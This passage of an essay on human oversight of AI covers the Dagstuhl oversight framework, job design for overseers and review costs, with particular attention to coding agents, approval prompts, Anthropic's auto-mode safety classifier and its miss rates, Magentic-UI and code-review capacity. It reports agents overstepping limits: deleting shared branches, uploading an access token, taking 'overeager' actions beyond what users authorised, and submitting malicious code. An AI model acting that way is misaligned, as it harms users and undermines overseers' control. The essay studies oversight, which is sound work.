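*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, accepts much of this criticism and warns that merely having an overseer can create an illusion of control. But it argues that institutions can design oversight properly, and should judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

The framework sets conditions for both halves of the job. An overseer can monitor a system only if the relevant information is available and she can detect and interpret it. She can intervene only if she is capable of acting and a suitable action is feasible at that moment. Each condition is easy to miss in an ordinary office:

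| Condition | The recruiter fails it if |
|---|---|
| Information is available | She sees the shortlist but not the CVs that the program rejected |
| She can detect it | The rejected CVs are in a folder that nobody has time to open |
| She can interpret it | She sees that women rank lower but doesn't know whether their experience differed |
| She is able to act | Only her manager can change a ranking |
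| The action is feasible | The program has already e-mailed the rejections |

The framework also separates three layers of oversight. The recruiter works in real time on individual applications. At the systemic layer, someone else reviews results over weeks or months and can have the program retrained or redesigned. A compliance officer enforces the law and the contract. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, real-time overseers had to prevent a problem that is mostly visible at the systemic layer. The supermarket would be much more likely to find it if an analyst compared the program's results for men and women every month.

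Adding overseers can also lead each one to leave the work to the others. The framework's developers tried out a template for documenting oversight in four fields, and the hiring example revealed this risk between two designated overseers. The Act's two-person rule for biometric matches could create the same risk. Filling in the template exposed such flaws on paper, but the trial did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors. The developers also acknowledge that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria, and that real-time oversight may be impossible for some systems made up of several AI agents.

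### Oversight as a job

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human in the loop needs a real job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked what that job should be like. They ran four workshops, each with three experts in computer science or psychology who oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

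Many participants tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking for points it had wrongly awarded, or concentrating on borderline marks. Some chose the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. In discussion, participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, to understand how the AI reached its marks, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues and with the AI. They then designed paper versions of a better screen.

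Faas and colleagues linked these wishes to a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master something and make their own decisions, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. They argue that overseers need motivation to be effective, because someone who is bored or sees no point in the job will not do it carefully for long. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent and trained, but does not require that the work be bearable for years.

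The study is based on a few people's reactions to a short exercise, and it did not test whether the new designs would help them find more errors. Higher satisfaction does not always mean higher accuracy, as Buçinca and colleagues' experiment showed. An overseer who checks the tests she enjoys marking may be content but miss the AI's mistakes in the untidy ones. An employer would therefore have to measure both satisfaction and accuracy. It could, for example, let overseers choose some of their work and also give them a random sample that includes some known errors.

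### Whether review cancels the time saved

Better job design cannot help if the review takes as long as the original work. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about police forces that use general-purpose AI, such as large language models, to summarise evidence or assess risks. Their paper, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, had not yet been peer reviewed.

Relins and Birks contrast language models with older, narrower tools. A risk score does one limited task with a known error rate, and the police officer adds what she knows about the wider situation. A language model that summarises a case file does the officer's analysis for her. To find an error in the summary, she has to know what a correct one would contain. Unless she already knows this, and so did not need the model, she has to do the analysis again. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force saves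 time only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. The model's fluent prose adds to the problem, as do the reasons it gives for its conclusions, which may not be what produced them.

Checking can be much quicker than doing, so the claim is wrong when put that strongly. Translators at Autodesk, for example, worked much faster when they corrected a machine's draft, and the results were no worse. A translator can compare each sentence with its original, so she doesn't have to retranslate the whole text to check it.

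A summary is different because it can go wrong by leaving something out. Suppose an officer takes two minutes to read each page of a 60-page file, then 30 minutes to write a summary of the whole file. An AI writes a summary of 20 statements, each linked to a page. She can read it in five minutes and check each statement against its page in a minute and a half.

| What the officer does | Minutes | Errors she can find |
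|---|---|---|
| Reads the file and writes the summary herself | 150 | – |
| Reads only the AI's summary | 5 | Statements that look odd |
| Checks each statement against its page | 35 | False statements |
| Reads the whole file and the AI's summary | 125 | False statements and omissions |

If false statements are the main danger, she can check every statement in the summary and still save 115 minutes. If the summary leaves out an earlier report of violence, she will find it only by reading the whole file, which leaves a saving of only 25 minutes. The argument therefore holds for omissions, which are often the most important errors in police work. A force could read one file in ten in full and check only the summary's statements for the rest, at an average of 44 minutes a file. It would learn how often the AI leaves out something important, but the omissions in the files it didn't read in full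 would remain.

These figures also leave out the officer's own mistakes. She too may overlook the report of violence on page 47, so a fair test would compare her unaided summaries with the AI's. Relins and Birks offer no such measurements for any police task. They recommend that forces stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have made these measurements, and that forces choose a narrow tool where one is enough.

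Police would struggle to limit the summaries to routine matters, where an omission does little harm, because according to Relins and Birks, nobody can reliably tell in advance which matters are routine. An incident summary may seem like a minor convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger. The AI Act has the same problem, because it can exempt a system from the high-risk rules if the system only does preparatory work for an assessment and does not profile people. In the SCHUFA case, the Court refused to let an agency escape its duties by calling a score mere preparation. A summary affects a supervisor's decision in much the same way if she never checks the information it is based on.

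## Coding agents, approval prompts and code review

Software developers now have to check a machine's work every day. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands on a developer's computer. Suppose a developer at an online shop types "some customers get the discount twice, please fix it". The agent searches the code for the discount, opens the files it finds, edits one and runs the shop's automated tests. Each result goes back into the model, which uses it to choose the next step. If a test fails, the agent edits the file again. It stops when the model produces a closing message instead of another command.

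The developer then submits the changes as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and discuss before anyone merges it into the shared code. People can step in at four points:

| Point | What the person sees | What she can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing a plan | A list of intended steps in ordinary language | Everything, because nothing has happened yet |
| Approving an action | One command or edit, before it runs | She can refuse it, but may not be able to reverse it afterwards |
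| Interrupting | A running record of the agent's steps | Edits to files, but not every command |
| Reviewing the pull request | The old and new code side by side, often with test results | The change to the code, but nothing the agent did elsewhere |

Code edits are easy to undo because version control stores earlier versions, but other actions are harder to reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, the agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Rejecting the pull request later would not have restored the branches. Approving actions protects data and other people's systems while the agent works, and reviewing the pull request protects the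 software from bad code.

### How people answer permission prompts

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code could at first only read files by default, and needed the user's explicit approval to edit a file or run a command. Anthropic's post on auto mode reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Users rejected plans far more often, 39 per cent of the time.

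Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The approval rate does not prove this, because most of the commands are probably harmless. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while they have little reason to reject a command to run the tests.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed each tester a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also put the same commands through its automated screening. The counts it published imply these results:

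| | Screening blocked it | Screening allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the screening caught 89.0 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6 per cent, barely more than the screening alone. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

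These are a developer's own figures, published to support a change to its product. The testers were not working on their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. That might explain the low catch rate, but it doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

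### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to see how supervision changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 per cent.

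Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But the figures don't measure whether users watch the turns they let run. Among requests from other companies' software, people also supervised complex work less, with some form of human oversight covering 67 per cent of the agent's actions on complex tasks and 87 per cent on simple ones.

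Independent data support only part of this account. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. However, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic counts these questions as a safeguard. Users in *SWE-chat* also objected to the agent's response after about 46 per cent of prompts. Like the rejected plans, this suggests that people engage more with a plan or a result than with a single command.

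An approval setting may also do less than its label implies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The researchers selected "Needs approval" for a tool in Anthropic's Claude assistant (separate from Claude Code), but the assistant still created an e-mail draft without asking them. An automated reviewer had apparently approved the draft, but the screen did not show this. The researchers also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

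### Automated screening

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files within the project, because people can review those edits later through version control. Most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to allow something dangerous.

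The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check then reasons about whatever the filter blocked and lets most of the harmless actions through. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

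An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The test included only 52 of these, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

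When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and announced in October that it would make it the default in most Claude apps.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, and a model graded the harm. The comparison would also mislead if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

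Anthropic said in its August announcement that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. In an earlier post, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Both can be true, because the announcement compares auto mode with what typical users do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

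### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement, which Microsoft researchers built for an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The user does more at the start and gets fewer prompts later. The agent first proposes a plan in numbered steps. The user can rewrite any step, and nothing runs until she accepts the plan. If she knows that only the manufacturer sells a certain laptop charger, she can change the shop in step one instead of watching the agent search the wrong site.

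While the agent works, the user can see its browser and take control of it, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand it back. The agent can also ask the user for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this rule through informal testing, because they had no data on when an interruption was worthwhile. Horvitz's method for deciding when to act, ask or wait would need such data.

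Whether an action needs the user's approval depends on whether it can be undone. The developers label each type of action in advance. Scrolling runs without a prompt because it can always be undone, but the user must approve a file upload because it can't be. Clicking a button might be harmless or might complete a purchase, so a language model decides for each click whether to ask the user.

To test whether this help improved results, Mozannar and colleagues used 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general tasks such as searching the web and reading files. A second language model played the part of the user:

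| Arrangement | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for the task | 51.9% |

In the last arrangement, the agent asked for help on only 10 per cent of the tasks. But the simulated user also commented on plans, and it supplied the final answer on 18 per cent of tasks, when the agent had none. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the user doing the task. Simulated users never get bored or distracted, and translators using TransType had already shown how far real users can fall short of simulated ones.

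Mozannar and colleagues then watched 12 people use the system for an hour, with three tasks running at once. Participants liked editing the plan, and one called it their favourite part of the interface from a safety perspective. They wanted approval prompts for payments and e-mails, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Some wanted a third option besides yes and no, so they could tell the agent what to do instead.

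One participant went through the code and all the screenshots, while others looked closely only if the answer seemed odd. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway. The study did not measure how many of the agent's errors people caught, so it shows which controls they valued but not how well they supervised the agent.

### How much a team can review

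Even if a team gets the prompts right, somebody still has to review the code. Suppose a team produces 20 changes a day, each of which takes 30 minutes to review. That is 10 hours of work, or two hours each for five reviewers. If agents double the output to 40 changes, the team needs 20 hours. It can get back to 10 in several ways:

| What the team does | Changes people review | Minutes each | Hours | Main risk |
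|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 20 | The queue grows |
| Makes each change half as large | 40 | 15 | 10 | Reviewers lose sight of how the pieces fit together |
| Lets automated tests clear half of them | 20 | 30 | 10 | Nobody sees what the tests miss |
| Reviews everything less thoroughly | 40 | 15 | 10 | Reviewers miss defects that take longer to find |

The last three rows look the same to a manager who counts only hours and finished changes. If the team does nothing and still has only 10 hours, the queue grows by 20 changes a day and reaches 100 after a working week. This puts strong pressure on the team to move to the last row, especially since a reviewer can approve a change with one click. Agents do not make the reviewer read faster, and finding the error is the part that takes the most effort, as Kay argued about translation.

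### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of that rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, using colleagues' output in the same month as a baseline, and estimated that AI use raised output by about 46%. Stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant. The company gave developers unlimited AI budgets, so other companies would probably see smaller gains.

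Reviewers did not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company's response was mainly to automate:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

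The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total number of pull requests more than tripled. If the company previously had 100 pull requests in a given period, 11 got no human review. With 310 in the same period, about 99 got none. The number that received a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so the total amount of careful review increased somewhat, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

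The company's median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If review time grew in proportion, the 40 changes in the earlier example would need about 35 hours of review instead of 20. Pull requests that received a written comment also took longer. The slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026.

Human-written code also received less review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the rest to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging.

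### What flat revert rates show

Under the lighter review, the share of pull requests the company merged fell only a little, from 91 to 85 per cent. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because a lenient reviewer merges bad code as readily as good. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are a better measure, and their share of all pull requests declined slightly.

This is evidence against a sudden rise in failures that make a team revert a change. It is consistent with automated reviewers having caught most of what people no longer looked for. But a team reverts a change only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to remove the change rather than repair it.

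Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20 of them because they obviously break the website. Reviewers then start checking less carefully and let through 50 more changes with subtle faults, such as a discount that is wrong only for refunds. Developers fix some of these faults weeks later with ordinary changes rather than reverts, and never find the others, so the revert rate stays at 2 per cent.

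Other figures from the company do not rule this out. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and pull requests overall by 1.8. The researchers had no records showing whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow their own AI-written changes with a fix than with a new feature. Neither measure covers security weaknesses or code that becomes hard to maintain. Review also teaches colleagues how the software works, and a revert rate does not measure whether they are still learning this.

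Evidence from open projects is mixed on how much review AI-written code gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little stake in the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Comment counts can overstate human review, since bots wrote about half of the comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

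*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people cause it. The review rate for what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

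### Approving each action or setting limits first

People who want a human to approve each action can argue that some harm cannot be undone. An agent can delete a database before any reviewer sees the pull request. They can also argue that the classifier most often misjudges what the user meant to authorise, which only the user knows. Two of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study wanted more approval prompts than were strictly necessary, so that they would not miss an important decision.

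According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues against a legal requirement for people to approve every action an agent takes, warning that it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in selling longer-running agents, but its users' behaviour supports the point, since people can approve a required prompt without reading it.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that need approval, ten of them dangerous, and a developer spends 10 seconds on each prompt. She would need almost 28 hours. If she caught dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, she would stop one or two of the ten. At the error rates Anthropic reported for both stages of its classifier, the classifier would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Reviewing those 48 would take her eight minutes, and she could give each one proper attention.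 About two dangerous actions would still get through without her seeing them.

Limits set in advance can prevent some of the harm from mistakes by the classifier or the developer. An agent that has no password for the live database cannot delete it, whatever either of them decides. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the rest of the computer. However, someone has to configure each new tool, and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Developers who find this tedious may grant broad access once and forget about it, as many already do with approval prompts.

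Limiting an agent's access does not ensure that its code is right. An agent with permission to edit only the discount file can still get the discount wrong. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift from checking by the developer to relying on evidence that the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. This saves time if the tests are good. But if the agent also wrote the tests, they may pass because they contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

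Human review can stop what the other checks miss, but only if someone reads the change. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a case in which a maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files unchecked, reasoning that people can review the edits later, but at the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests got no human review.
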